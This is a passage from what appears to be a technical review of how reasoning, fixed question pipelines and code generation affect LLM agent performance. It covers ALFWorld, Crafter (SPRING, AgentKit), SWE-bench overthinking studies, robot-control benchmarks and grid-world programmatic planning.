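The synonym test is flawed because the replacement step also altered letters inside other words. The printed example, for instance, contains the command "oballpointpen refrigerator 1" instead of "open refrigerator 1". A model that copied this command would have failed, which may explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo fell to 1.6% while GPT-3.5 Instruct coped.

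### What the 2024 models leave open

Verma and colleagues' first version had no act-only runs, so it couldn't show whether thoughts helped. The journal version, Bhambri, Verma and Kambhampati (2025), *Do Think Tags Really Help LLMs Plan?*, adds these runs. Thoughts raised the share of games completed from 43.3% to 56.6% for Claude Opus and from 44% to 50.7% for GPT-3.5 Instruct, but lowered it from 34.3% to 27.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 70% to 26.7% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 drop is the largest effect of thoughts in either version, and it is the opposite of the benefit ReAct reported.

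With 60 games per cell, smaller differences mean little. The confidence intervals in the journal version have the width expected for 100 games in every cell, so they are too narrow for GPT-4 and Claude Opus. Bhambri and colleagues also tested WebShop, an online shopping task on which Yao and colleagues had reported 40% with thoughts and 30% without. No model got above 8% with any prompt, which leaves little room for differences between prompts.

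The format of the model's answers may have mattered more than the thoughts. Claude models scored zero with the original prompt until Bhambri and colleagues added an instruction to output only one action at a time. The same instruction cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's score to 1%. GPT-4o scored zero with every prompt because it wrote justifications before its actions, and the harness couldn't read output in that format. The researchers chose not to write more tolerant code for extracting actions, so that all models faced the same conditions.

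Other groups got far higher scores from ReAct in the same game. It averaged 79.4% in *ReSpAct* (2024), which also used GPT-4o, and reached about 90% in *TRAD* (2024), but *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) reports difficulty reproducing the original results. Given this spread, a ReAct score on ALFWorld depends as much on the harness as on reasoning.

The study also covers only text games and models that wrote thoughts because a prompt showed them how. Models from 2024 that imitate a format closely may perform poorly when given a long or unfamiliar example, but this is weak evidence about models trained to reason.

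### Reasoning budgets and robot bodies

With a reasoning model, an experimenter can change the amount of reasoning without rewriting the examples. Berman and colleagues varied the amount across their robot tests and found little effect on most results, with many differences within the standard error.

The clearest comparison is on the eleven navigation tasks, where the model steers a four-legged robot that can already walk. Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 out of 100 with no reasoning, a 20,000-token reasoning budget, or maximum effort on an adaptive setting that lets the model choose how much to reason. Opus 4.7's scores stayed within 4 points of each other. Mythos Preview scored 40.2 on the adaptive setting at low effort, about 49 with 20,000 tokens, and 54.1 at maximum effort. Part of that range comes from the low-effort setting, which did worse than all others for almost every model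 that offered it. Still, Mythos Preview was the only model to gain as much from reasoning as from a good perceptual aid.

On the pendulum and the hopping machine, newer models did worse with a larger reasoning budget. Berman and colleagues suspect that the models overengineered simple problems. In the standing and balancing tests, only GPT-5.4 benefited significantly from a larger budget. Berman and colleagues suggest that planning interferes with quick reactions in the other models. The simulator again waited for each answer, so slow answers can't be the reason. More reasoning made no major difference to the Claude models when they controlled the robot arm.

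The type of skill may explain some of this. *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (Peng, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested separate skills in a simulated house, where the model moves by commands such as "rotate right" with a number of degrees. The models described what they saw well, and the commercial ones generally completed more than half of the planning tasks, in which ready-made commands handled the movement. When the models had to find an object, approach it and centre it in view themselves, the best performer, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, succeeded in only about 35% of attempts. Written reasoning can establish that a plate must leave the cupboard before it can reach the stove, but choosing between 12 and 15 degrees depends on measurement, which more text may not improve.

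A reasoning budget is also an upper limit that a model may never reach. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote robot programs with a limit of either 32,000 or 4,000 reasoning tokens per request. It used a median of 420 tokens per turn under the high limit and 387 under the low one, so sessions under the two settings were indistinguishable. Staying below the limit can't fully explain the results for Opus 4.6, since one of its settings switched reasoning off.

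### Thinking in place of acting

Reasoning can also do harm if it replaces observation. *The Danger of Overthinking* (Cuadron, Li, et al., 2025) describes a *reasoning-action dilemma*, in which an agent must choose between acting to get feedback and reasoning about what would happen. It defines *overthinking* as relying too heavily on internal reasoning while failing to seek or use external feedback. More computing power doesn't fix this, because the agent is still reasoning from an incomplete or mistaken picture of its environment.

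They ran 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that an agent solves by reading, editing and testing code. From about 4,000 recorded attempts they identified three patterns. In *analysis paralysis*, the agent keeps planning and hardly acts. In *rogue actions*, it issues a chain of dependent actions without waiting for the result of the first. In *premature disengagement*, it stops because of an outcome that it predicted in its reasoning but never checked. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored each attempt from 0 to 10 for these patterns without knowing whether the attempt had succeeded. Its scores correlated strongly with those of four experts on a sample of 20 attempts.

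Models with higher overthinking scores solved fewer problems. This correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the score counts giving up early and ignoring errors, which are ways of failing a task whatever causes them. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, but some reasoning models didn't fit this pattern. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3, a similar model without the reasoning training.

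Cuadron and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning within a single model, OpenAI's o1, which is a better test of whether reasoning itself does harm. o1 solved 29.1% of the problems at high effort and 21.0% at low effort. They define overthinking as a failure to use feedback, and o1 did slightly less of it at high effort, with an average score of 2.4 against 2.8. An agent can therefore reason at length without overthinking in this sense.

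The low setting was cheaper, at $400 for the whole set against $1,400. Running it twice and keeping the attempt with the lower overthinking score solved 27.3% of the problems for $800. But changing the interface brought the largest gain. When o1 at high effort returned its actions through function calling, a built-in structured format for commands, it solved 47.7%, which was 18.6 points more than without function calling. That was over twice the gain from raising the effort.

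### Where longer reasoning helps an agent

Later tests, mostly on computer tasks, show clear gains in some settings. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) gives agents episodes of five tasks that involve searching for the right tool. With more reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from completing 55% of the episodes to all of them. In a version where the environment drifts, its completion rate rose from 10% to 90%. Each figure comes from only 20 episodes, but the gaps are large.

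In *Sanzaru* (2026), teams of agents with different information try to defuse a simulated bomb. Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of 216 episodes without reasoning, 30.6% with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens, and 59.7% with no limit. The limited budget mainly helped teams act before time ran out. Timeouts fell from 75 to 41, but wrong actions rose from 97 to 109. Unlimited reasoning helped most where several actions in a row had to stay correct as the bomb changed, raising success there from 8.3% to 50%. Both tests require the agent to keep track of a changing situation, which was also the purpose of the thoughts in ALFWorld.

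More reasoning helps only up to a point. In *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a web agent's success rate rose from 24.3% with a reasoning budget of 256 tokens to 32.5% with 8,192, then fell to about 26% with 16,384. When the model chose how much to reason, it did as well as with the best fixed budget.

Agents with a limited number of steps can also waste them. *CLASHarness* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer. Higher reasoning effort improved five of ten models and left four unchanged, but Gemini 3.5 Flash dropped from 13.5% to 3.0%. It repeated its reasoning and hit the 20-step limit in nearly 92% of its failed rounds. Across the ten models, those that used more reasoning tokens tended to score lower, even though raising the effort of a single model usually helped or did no harm. A weaker model may need more text to complete a task, so comparing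 models by the length of their reasoning is a poor way to judge whether reasoning helps.

More reasoning effort barely reduces some errors. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), GPT-5.4 mini received reports of software bugs that didn't exist, so the correct response was to change nothing. The model left the code unchanged in 61.5% of cases at the lowest effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference within the margin of error. Changing the prompt helped more, because the agent needed to be told that leaving the code alone was acceptable.

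Higher reasoning effort doesn't always make an agent overthink. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that agents at higher effort can spend a smaller share of their reasoning on drawing conclusions from what they already have, and more on fetching and interpreting information, checking results and recovering from errors. The split varies a lot by task.

But checking helps only if the model reads the evidence correctly. *TuringSpace* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 125 visual puzzles that they had to solve by clicking and dragging on a screen, such as moving a sofa around a corner. People solved 94.1% of the puzzles, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, solved 74.1%. The strongest models failed mostly because they misread the screenshot, even when it showed the result of their own action. Stronger models didn't reason more overall than weaker ones, but they spent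 a larger share of their reasoning on the hard puzzles.

In the models with public weights, reasoning rarely corrected an early wrong belief and often included made-up evidence for it. A false statement that the plate is in the gripper can therefore persist even when the next picture shows the plate on the floor. Ding and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 55,000 correct solutions that contained only screenshots and actions, with no written reasoning, and its score rose from 1.6% to 33.1%.

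## Reasoning through a fixed sequence of questions

An external pipeline can set what the model reasons about before every action and have it output only the name of an action. Experiments with such pipelines show what external structure adds when the model writes no code.

### Nine questions for every move

In *SPRING* (2023), Wu, Prabhumoye and colleagues had GPT-4 play Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The player moves around a grid, collects materials, makes tools, and has to eat, drink, sleep and survive monsters. There are 17 actions and 22 achievements, many of which depend on earlier ones. For example, the player needs a stone pickaxe to mine the iron for an iron pickaxe. The agent earns one point for each achievement it unlocks, and its score rises or falls by 0.1 with each point of health it gains or loses.

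SPRING first builds a manual from the source text of the paper that introduced Crafter. Code sends the model each paragraph with two questions about whether it would help a player, and keeps the paragraphs that get at least one yes. It then asks the model four questions about each remaining paragraph, such as what actions exist and what each one requires. A final prompt removes duplicates. The resulting text, $C$, goes into every later prompt.

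GPT-4 receives a text description of the screen instead of the image. Hand-written code recognises the tiles and lists the nearest object of each kind with its distance and direction, the tile the player faces, the player's health, food, drink and energy, and the inventory.

At every step of the game, outside code then asks the model nine questions, which Wu and colleagues arranged in a directed acyclic graph. Each question is a node, and an arrow from one question to another means that the second needs the first one's answer. The arrows never form a loop, so the code can always find an order in which to ask. The answer to question $q_v$ at step $t$ is

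$$A^t_{q_v} = M\big(C,\; d^{\,t-1},\; d^{\,t},\; \{A^t_{q_u} : q_u \to q_v\},\; q_v\big)$$

where $M$ is the model, $d^{\,t-1}$ and $d^{\,t}$ are the last two descriptions of the screen, and the set in braces contains the answers to the questions that feed directly into $q_v$. The model sees none of the other answers. Code searches the last answer for the name of one of the 17 actions and carries it out. If it finds none, it uses "Do", which interacts with whatever the player is facing.

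In a sample game that Wu and colleagues print, the player has walked up to a tree with an empty inventory. These are some of the questions at that step, with GPT-4's answers in shortened form:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What does each object in view provide, and what does it require? | The tree gives wood and needs no tool. Stone needs a wood pickaxe. The cow gives food and leather and needs a weapon. |
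| "For each object in the list, are the requirements met for the interaction?" | Yes for the tree, no for the stone and the cow. |
| "List top 3 sub-tasks the player should follow." | Collect wood, make a wood pickaxe, kill the cow. |
| Which five actions should the player take? | Do (on the tree), move south, Do (on the stone), place a table, make a wood pickaxe. |
| "For each action in the list, are the requirements met?" | Yes for the first, because the player is facing the tree. |
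| "Choose the best executable action from above." | Do. |

The action is right, although Crafter has no leather. GPT-4 seems to have taken it from Minecraft. Two steps earlier it made the worse mistake of answering that the player needed a pickaxe to chop the tree, which would make the game impossible because making a pickaxe requires wood. The player walked on towards the tree anyway, since moving was the only action whose requirements were met, and at the next step GPT-4 no longer mentioned a pickaxe for the tree. A false thought in a ReAct loop stays in the context, whereas SPRING discards all its answers after each step. However, this means SPRING also loses its plans and anything it has learned about the game.

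### Results against reinforcement learning

Over five games, SPRING with GPT-4 earned an average reward of 12.3, compared with 14.3 for human experts and 2.1 for random play. DreamerV3, then the best reinforcement learning method on Crafter, reached 11.7 after a million steps of practice, the limit that the game's developer set for comparisons. PPO, a standard method, reached 4.2. SPRING had no practice. Its lead over DreamerV3 is smaller than the variation between runs, but it unlocked some difficult achievements, such as making a stone pickaxe and collecting iron, more than ten times as often as the reinforcement learning methods. It never placed a stone, which random exploration easily discovers. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the Crafter paper, which doesn't present placing stones as useful.

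Later methods have passed SPRING's reward of 12.3. Two that combine reinforcement learning with advice from a language model reached 12.5 and 12.7 after five million steps, according to *Subgoal Graph-Augmented Planning for LLM-Guided Open-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025). In a faster reimplementation of the game, a later method earned 69.7% of the maximum reward, according to *CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025). Human players earned 65.0%, and SPRING's reward in the original game is about 56% of the maximum. Park, Cho and Ahn also trained a policy for ten billion steps, which took about ten hours on one graphics card, and it earned 96%. SPRING needs up to 4,500 model calls per game, which Wu and colleagues priced at up to $270 with GPT-4.

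### Nine questions against "think step by step"

Wu and colleagues also ran SPRING with parts removed or replaced, again for five games each. The ± figures are standard deviations.

| Version | Questions per step | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Full SPRING | 9 | 12.3 ± 0.7 |
| "Let's think step-by-step", then choose an action | 2 | 7.3 ± 4.4 |
| The nine questions as a list, without the graph | 9 | 4.3 ± 3.9 |
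| Only the final question | 1 | 2.4 ± 1.3 |
| One fact deleted from the manual | 9 | 9.4 ± 1.8 |
| Manual reduced to the actions and their requirements | 9 | 8.2 ± 0.2 |
| No manual | 9 | 0.5 ± 0.2 |
| GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4 | 9 | 3.3 ± 2.9 |

The second row shows chain-of-thought prompting, where GPT-4 had the same manual and screen descriptions but decided for itself what to reason about. It did worse on average than full SPRING and was far less consistent. Wu and colleagues observed that its reasoning changed from one step to the next, so it couldn't stick to a good policy. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because full SPRING also makes nine calls per step instead of two, so GPT-4 writes more text before it acts, and the content of the questions differs too.

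The list version asks the same questions without the graph. Its reward fell to 4.3, lower than with the plain step-by-step prompt, though with five games and such large deviations that difference could be chance. GPT-4 might note early in the list that mining stone requires a wood pickaxe, then fail to use that fact when choosing an action. With the graph, each prompt is short and contains only the answers relevant to the question. The gain therefore came mostly from controlling which earlier answers the model sees, and the questions helped little without that control.

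The structure didn't make up for a weaker model. GPT-3.5 answered all nine questions and earned 3.3, not far above random play. Wu and colleagues attribute this to its poorer ability to follow detailed instructions, which the nine questions require at every step.

### The questions carry knowledge of the game

Like hand-made primitives, the questions are a form of human help. A person who knew that progress in Crafter depends on meeting prerequisites wrote questions about requirements, sub-tasks and priorities, and had the model check the requirements before choosing an action. A game of reflexes or bluffing would need different questions. A person also wrote the code that reads the screen, so GPT-4 did not have to judge distances. Wu and colleagues report that the exact wording of the questions mattered little, but give no figures.

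The manual is a second source of knowledge, and without it GPT-4 earned less reward than random play, even when asked all nine questions. When the manual omitted the fact that a wood pickaxe requires a table, the reward fell by about a quarter. The agent eventually discovered the requirement by trial and error, but lost time doing so.

Sun, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Agent Learning through World Dynamics Modeling*, separated structure from knowledge more directly, with GPT-4o on the same game. Their structure splits each decision into stages: code takes the next goal from a fixed order, the model ranks the sub-tasks, the agent rules out impossible actions, and the model picks one of the rest. The knowledge consists of rules that a model extracted from ten recorded human games and then checked against the recordings. These are the average rewards:

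| | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Fixed stages | 2.5 | 11.3 |

Neither helped much without the other. When a further stage derived tactics from the rules, such as blocking zombies with a stone, the reward rose to 14.5, about the level of human experts. With the same stages but SPRING's manual in place of the learned rules, the reward was 8.9. The manual lacked useful details, such as how many stones it takes to place one and which surfaces it can go on. The results of a fixed structure thus depend heavily on the facts supplied to it.

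### When the model changes

Wu led a second team that built on SPRING in *AgentKit* (Wu, Fan and colleagues, 2024). They ran SPRING's published code on GPT-4-turbo, a newer and cheaper version of GPT-4, and its reward fell from 12.3 to 7.1. Plain chain-of-thought prompting on GPT-4-turbo earned 3.9, so the questions still helped.

They suggest two reasons for the drop. GPT-4-turbo was worse at spatial reasoning, and it followed instructions more faithfully, which can hurt when the manual is incomplete. The Crafter paper, which served as the manual, omits how much wood a table takes, for instance. A model that sometimes departs from the manual may find the right amount by chance, while one that follows it closely can keep repeating an action that fails. The team didn't test these explanations. They compared the new run with the published GPT-4 result instead of repeating it, so a difference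 between the code and the original set-up could account for some of the drop. But Sun and colleagues ran the same code on GPT-4o and got 6.9, so the loss wasn't limited to GPT-4-turbo. The question list evidently worked better with the GPT-4 of 2023 than with its successors.

AgentKit keeps the graph but lets code add or remove nodes depending on an answer. Each node can also store results in a database that persists between steps. In the Crafter agent, one node checks whether the current goals still apply. If they do, the agent skips the planning questions, which saves more than a third of the tokens. Other nodes review the last 25 steps, collect feedback on each skill, and keep a list of facts that the manual leaves out.

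In one game the agent tried to place a table with one piece of wood and failed. It noticed that the table hadn't appeared, gathered more wood, and succeeded. It then recorded that a table takes two pieces, whereas SPRING has nowhere to record such a fact.

AgentKit's average reward was 12.8 over three games, at a cost of $138 compared with an estimated $243 for SPRING on GPT-4. Memory and reflection probably help, but AgentKit also differed from SPRING in using a mixture of three models and a richer description of the screen, which included the two nearest objects of each kind and the achievements still to unlock. On Crafter's other measure, which gives extra credit for unlocking many different achievements, even if only rarely, AgentKit scored 20.6% and SPRING 27.3%.

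Wu and colleagues also built a six-question graph for WebShop. It scored 69.4% with GPT-4-turbo and 70.2% with GPT-4, so this graph was much less sensitive to the choice of model. ReAct scored 66.6%, but with PaLM, an older model. The AgentKit figures come from only 100 shopping tasks, and *MASTER* (2025) reports that the public code covers only Crafter and lacks the details needed to rebuild the WebShop agent. According to Wu and colleagues, AgentKit's main limitations are the cost of the extra calls and the manual work of designing the questions.

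### Fixed structure on newer models

Park and colleagues tested SPRING on Qwen3.5-27B, a much newer model with public weights, in a harder setting. The agent started with nothing and had to obtain an iron pickaxe or an iron sword within 300 steps, or a diamond within 500. It failed all 100 attempts at each item. When a hand-written planner supplied one sub-goal at a time, SPRING made the pickaxe in 5% of attempts and the sword in 7%, but never found a diamond.

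The same planner did far better when a small trained policy chose the moves, reaching 44%, 46% and 7%. The trained policy still reached 22%, 41% and 7% when Qwen3.5-27B did the planning, so the model's planning was not the main problem. SPRING's weakness here was in choosing individual moves, which the nine questions were supposed to support. The test can't show whether the questions helped, because it had no run with free reasoning on the same model. The model, with 27 billion parameters, is also far from the strongest available.

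Tests on stronger models use a looser structure. In *Procedural Graphs* (2026), Lu, Chen and colleagues keep a graph of procedures outside the model. Each arrow from one step to a possible next step has notes on when and how to take it and what to avoid. At each turn, code finds the agent's last action in the graph and retrieves the part within two steps of it. A second call to the model turns that part into advice for the current situation. A ReAct agent reads the advice but can ignore it, whereas SPRING's questions are compulsory.

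On ALFWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 86.6% of the games with plain ReAct and 93.3% with the graph, though the confidence intervals overlap and the graph needs an extra call per step. On HotpotQA, the graph made almost no difference to the same model (74.5% against 74.6%). Across six benchmarks and four models, the graph came first or joint first in 21 of 24 combinations when compared with ReAct and six other ways of reusing past experience.

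One of those methods extracts fixed sequences of steps from earlier runs. In ALFWorld, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 94.8% to 99.3%, the best result for that model, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 86.6% to 67.2%. Three years after SPRING, a fixed procedure can still help one model and hurt another.

Lu and colleagues also reduce the manual work by having a model compare failed runs with successful ones and propose changes to the graph. Code keeps a change only if the agent does at least as well on a separate set of tasks. Starting from a minimal skeleton, this process produced graphs that matched or beat hand-designed ones.

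## Writing the plan as a program

A list of actions fixes every move in advance, while a loop like ReAct or SPRING goes back to the model before each move. A program can hold the decisions as well as the moves. The one below puts the plate on the stove, using primitives like those that Fu and colleagues supply:

```python
stove, _, size = get_object_pose("stove", return_bbox_extent=True)
lift = np.array([0, 0, 0.15])              # 15 cm straight up

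for attempt in range(3):
    before, _ = get_object_pose("plate")
    grip, turn = sample_grasp_pose("plate")
    open_gripper()
    goto_pose(grip, turn, z_approach=0.1)
    close_gripper()
    goto_pose(grip + lift, turn)
    after, _ = get_object_pose("plate")
    if after[2] - before[2] > 0.1:         # the plate rose with the hand
        offset = after - (grip + lift)     # from the hand to the plate's centre
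        goal = stove + np.array([0, 0, size[2] / 2 + 0.02])
        goto_pose(goal - offset, turn, z_approach=0.1)
        open_gripper()
        break
else:
    raise RuntimeError("three grips failed, plate not lifted")
```

The model writes this program once, and the robot then needs no further model calls. With one named action per call, the same job would take at least six calls, or 15 to 30 seconds at the speed Berman and colleagues give for models without extended reasoning. Writing code can also improve control. Some of their models balanced a four-legged robot far better with a Python controller than by setting its motors directly, and speed doesn't explain the difference because the simulator waited for every command.

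The loop and the condition respond to things the model couldn't know when it wrote the program. If the fingers miss, the plate's measured height doesn't change, so the program finds the plate again and retries. Python does the arithmetic exactly, including the distance from the hand to the plate's centre, which the first plate program ignored. After three misses the program stops with an error message, which the harness can send to the model. The program can also be reused when the plate is somewhere else, or with "pan" in place of "plate".

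### The first robot programs from language models

*Code as Policies*, a 2022 paper from Google, used Codex, a model trained on code, to write robot programs. The prompt looks like the start of a Python file. It has import statements that name the robot's available functions, followed by examples that each pair an instruction, written as a comment, with the code that carries it out. The new instruction goes at the end as another comment, and the model continues the file. For "move the red block a bit to the right", Codex wrote one line that gets the block's position from an object detector and adds 0.1 to its left-right coordinate, and another that passes the new position to a primitive that picks the block up and puts it down there. The example in the prompt moved a bowl by 0.3, so the model chose the smaller distance for "a bit" itself. It also wrote a `while` loop when the instruction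 called for one, although none of the examples contained a loop.

The model may also call functions that don't exist yet. The harness parses the code, finds each missing function, prompts the model to write it in a separate call, and checks the new function in the same way. In one case, Codex used an undefined function for finding objects above a certain size. A second call wrote that function, which used another undefined function to compute an object's area, and a third call wrote that one. Codex solved 95% of 37 robotics programming problems this way, and 81% when it had to write everything in one piece. Before running any program, the harness rejects code that contains import statements or other commands that could reach outside the robot's functions.

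The main comparison used a simulated arm that moves coloured blocks and bowls. The baselines were CLIPort, a policy trained on 30,000 demonstrations, and a language model that planned in words. The tests covered eight multi-step tasks, such as putting blocks in matching bowls, and six spatial tasks, such as placing blocks in a diagonal line. Each task had 50 attempts, and the table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

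| What was new in the test | Tasks | CLIPort | Plan in words | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Multi-step | 79 | 86 | 97 |
| Nothing | Spatial | 97 | not possible | 89 |
| Objects and places | Multi-step | 37 | 88 | 98 |
| Objects and places | Spatial | 0 | not possible | 73 |
| Objects, places and instructions | Multi-step | 0 | 64 | 80 |
| Objects, places and instructions | Spatial | 0 | not possible | 62 |

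CLIPort beat the programs only on spatial tasks it had trained on. The planner that used words couldn't attempt the spatial tasks because its steps couldn't express exact coordinates. On the multi-step tasks, programs beat plans in words by 10 to 16 points. The group also ran programs on real robots but didn't measure how often they succeeded.

A smaller test isolates the benefit of exact arithmetic. It asks 51 questions, such as which block is closest to the blue bowl, and gives all the positions as text. Codex got 35% right when it answered directly, 58% with chain-of-thought prompting, and 98% when it wrote code. With chain-of-thought prompting, it could compare positions but made mistakes in multi-step calculations. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes, so the gap may now be smaller.

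### Plans with comments and checks

*ProgPrompt* (Singh, Blukis and colleagues, 2022) applied the same idea to household chores in VirtualHome. Its prompt imports the permitted actions, lists the objects in the home, and shows three example chores written as Python functions. Comments in these functions name the next sub-task, such as "grab salmon", and assertions check that an action is possible and give a fallback if it isn't. For instance, before grabbing the salmon, the program checks that the agent is close to it and otherwise runs `find(salmon)`. The harness settles each check by giving a language model the relevant facts about the home, so these programs still need some model calls while they run.

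Singh and colleagues had GPT-3 write programs for ten chores, five times each, and 34% of the attempts succeeded. Removing the checks from the prompt's examples lowered the rate to 28%, removing the comments lowered it to 30%, and removing both lowered it to 18%. The comments work like chain-of-thought prompting inside the code. Plans written in words never fully succeeded, whether they came from Singh and colleagues' own prompt or from Huang and colleagues' procedure.

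Part of that gap arose because a second model had to translate each natural-language step into a command. Only 36% to 45% of the resulting actions ran, compared with 84% for the programs. A model that writes code from a given list of functions mostly uses commands that exist. The programs still failed both chores that needed more than ten actions.

### One program for a whole class of puzzles

In these experiments the model wrote a new program for each instruction. In *Code-Driven Planning in Grid Worlds with Large Language Models*, Vaithinathan Aravindan, Tang and Kejriwal (2025) instead asked for one program that solves every instance of a task. They tested this method, called Iterative Programmatic Planning, with six models on two benchmarks.

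In GRASP, an agent on a grid has 20 steps to collect as much energy as it can. The 16,000 instances differ in where the energy and obstacles are, how much the agent can carry, whether it can move diagonally, and whether each step uses 0.3 units of energy. The other benchmark, MiniGrid, supplied the tasks Unlock, Door-Key and Unlock-Pickup, with 1,000 instances each. In Unlock-Pickup, the hardest, the agent has to fetch a box from a locked room. In both benchmarks the program receives the complete map and the rules never vary, so nothing unexpected happens during a run.

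The refinement procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes a program $f^{(0)}$ from a description of the task.
2. The harness runs the current program $f^{(t)}$ on a training set of instances and computes its average score $J$.
3. If $J$ is no higher than in the previous round, the procedure stops.
4. Otherwise the harness picks the three instances with the lowest scores and asks the model to revise the program in light of them. This gives $f^{(t+1)}$, and the procedure returns to step 2.

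Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues call the first step "direct generation", meaning code written in one pass, not direct action generation. In the table, the arrows run from the first program to the refined one. The GRASP figures are net energy, averaged over ten combinations of energy layout and obstacles. The other figures are the percentage of instances completed.

| Model | GRASP | Unlock | Door-Key | Unlock-Pickup |
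|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.5 → −0.4 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| o1 | 0.9 → 2.8 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 |
| o3-mini | 2.8 → 2.9 | 93 → 100 | 80 → 100 | 0 → 84 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.3 → 2.8 | 74 → 93 | 78 → 91 | 59 → 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −0.5 → 3.2 | 100 → 100 | 73 → 92 | 91 → 91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.9 → 1.6 | 0 → 100 | 94 → 85 | 91 → 91 |

Gemini's first program for GRASP uses breadth-first search, a standard algorithm guaranteed to find a shortest path, to plan a trip to each unit of energy and back. But it fetches only one unit per trip, even when the agent can carry more, and it never checks whether a trip uses more energy than it brings in.

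Refinement didn't always help. It lowered DeepSeek-R1's GRASP score in all ten combinations. The refined program gathered less when steps used no energy and lost less when they did, so it had apparently become more cautious. On MiniGrid, o1's first programs already completed every instance, and a further round of refinement cut its Unlock-Pickup reward from 0.95 to 0.65 (the maximum is 1). GPT-4o never completed a MiniGrid task.

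Most of the gains came in the first one or two rounds, after which a revision could lower the score substantially. A second round on GRASP cut o3-mini's score from 2.9 to 1.4. The procedure as printed returns the last program, which is the one that failed to improve, but the published scores match the best program in each series. The refined program from o1 and the first program from o3-mini have identical scores in all ten GRASP combinations. The two programs may be equivalent, or one row of the results may be a copying error.

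Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues also tried two other prompts on GRASP. One gave the model pseudocode for a simple greedy strategy that scores 0.9 by itself. With this prompt, o3-mini reached 1.4 and Claude 1.0, but o1 fell to −0.6. The other introduced the rules in stages, and the three models scored between 1.0 and 1.7.

### Programs against written-out action lists

Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues then compared o3-mini's refined programs with plans that o3-mini made by reasoning in words and listing its actions. In a two-step version, the model planned the first half, saw the updated grid, and planned the rest. They also included a short handwritten greedy program. Each figure is an average over 100 instances.

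| Task | Chain of thought | Chain of thought in two steps | Refined program | Hand-written program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRASP (net energy) | −1.03 | −1.91 | 0.16 | −3.61 |
| Unlock (reward) | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Door-Key (reward) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Unlock-Pickup (reward) | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

The paper's main result is that programs beat "direct elicitation of a solution" by 63% on MiniGrid and 116% on GRASP. Both figures compare programs with chain of thought, and the tables include no action lists written without reasoning. The 63% is the increase from 0.48 with chain of thought to 0.78 with programs on Unlock-Pickup alone. The two methods scored nearly the same on the other two MiniGrid tasks. The 116% is the gap of 1.19 units on GRASP divided by 1.03, because chain of thought scored −1.03, and a percentage of a negative score means little.

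On Unlock-Pickup, two-step chain of thought scored slightly higher than the program, though the difference could be due to chance. A single look at the grid halfway through helped about as much as the whole refinement procedure. The hand-written program did almost as well, which suggests that the MiniGrid tasks are easy for any sensible program.

On Unlock-Pickup, o3-mini's first program completed nothing, so its final score came from the feedback it got during refinement, which the chain-of-thought plans never had. On GRASP, its first program was already almost as good as the refined one, so GRASP is better evidence that code itself helps, at least on a task that is largely counting steps and finding short paths.

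The clearest advantage of a program is its lower cost. Writing and refining one with o3-mini cost about $0.08, paid once per task. A chain-of-thought plan for GRASP cost about $0.002 per instance, so the program is cheaper after 40 instances. Plans for all 16,000 instances would cost $32, or 400 times as much as the program. Refinement also takes time because the harness must run each new version on many training instances, but those runs need no model calls.

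### Code or one command at a time

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) surveys robot experiments from 2026 that compared writing code with making *tool calls*, in which the model issues one structured command, sees the result, and issues the next. In one, PyRUA-Lean, two agents had the same budget of model calls on 700 simulated tasks. The agent that wrote code succeeded on 71.7% of them and the agent that made tool calls on 63.1%. On tasks that both solved, the first cost $0.74 per attempt and the second $1.63. In another, SO-101 Bench, GPT-6.1 Sol succeeded in 40 of 60 attempts when it wrote code and 21 when it moved the robot's hand with tool calls, but the two conditions also used different harnesses.

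In an experiment called ALRM, by contrast, most large models scored higher with tool calls than with code. But language models assigned the scores by comparing the sequence of actions with a reference answer, and the robot functions returned placeholder positions, so the experiment can't establish which format completes more tasks.

Reusing a program saved money in the grid worlds, and it also saves time on robots. In RAX, another system that Li and colleagues describe, a coding agent explores a simulated task and then submits a finished program. On one task, generating the actions took 17 minutes in the first successful attempt, while the finished program took about 6 seconds per attempt.

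### Programming a robot dog

Programs also let a model operate hardware that nobody has prepared for it. For *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic randomly split eight of its researchers, none of them robotics experts, into two teams in August 2025. Each team had a day to get a robot dog to fetch a beach ball, and only one team could use Claude. Opus 4.1, the Claude model at the time, couldn't do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot.

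In June 2026, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) repeated the programming tasks with Claude Opus 4.7 working alone. A researcher plugged a laptop into the robot dog, entered the first prompt, and then only approved commands and moves to the next task. In three trials, Opus 4.7 connected to the dog's camera and lidar (a laser distance sensor), wrote a program to steer the dog, tracked its path, and detected the ball.

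| | Team without Claude | Team with Claude | Opus 4.7 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the four tasks both teams finished | 361 minutes | 181 minutes | 9 min 35 s |
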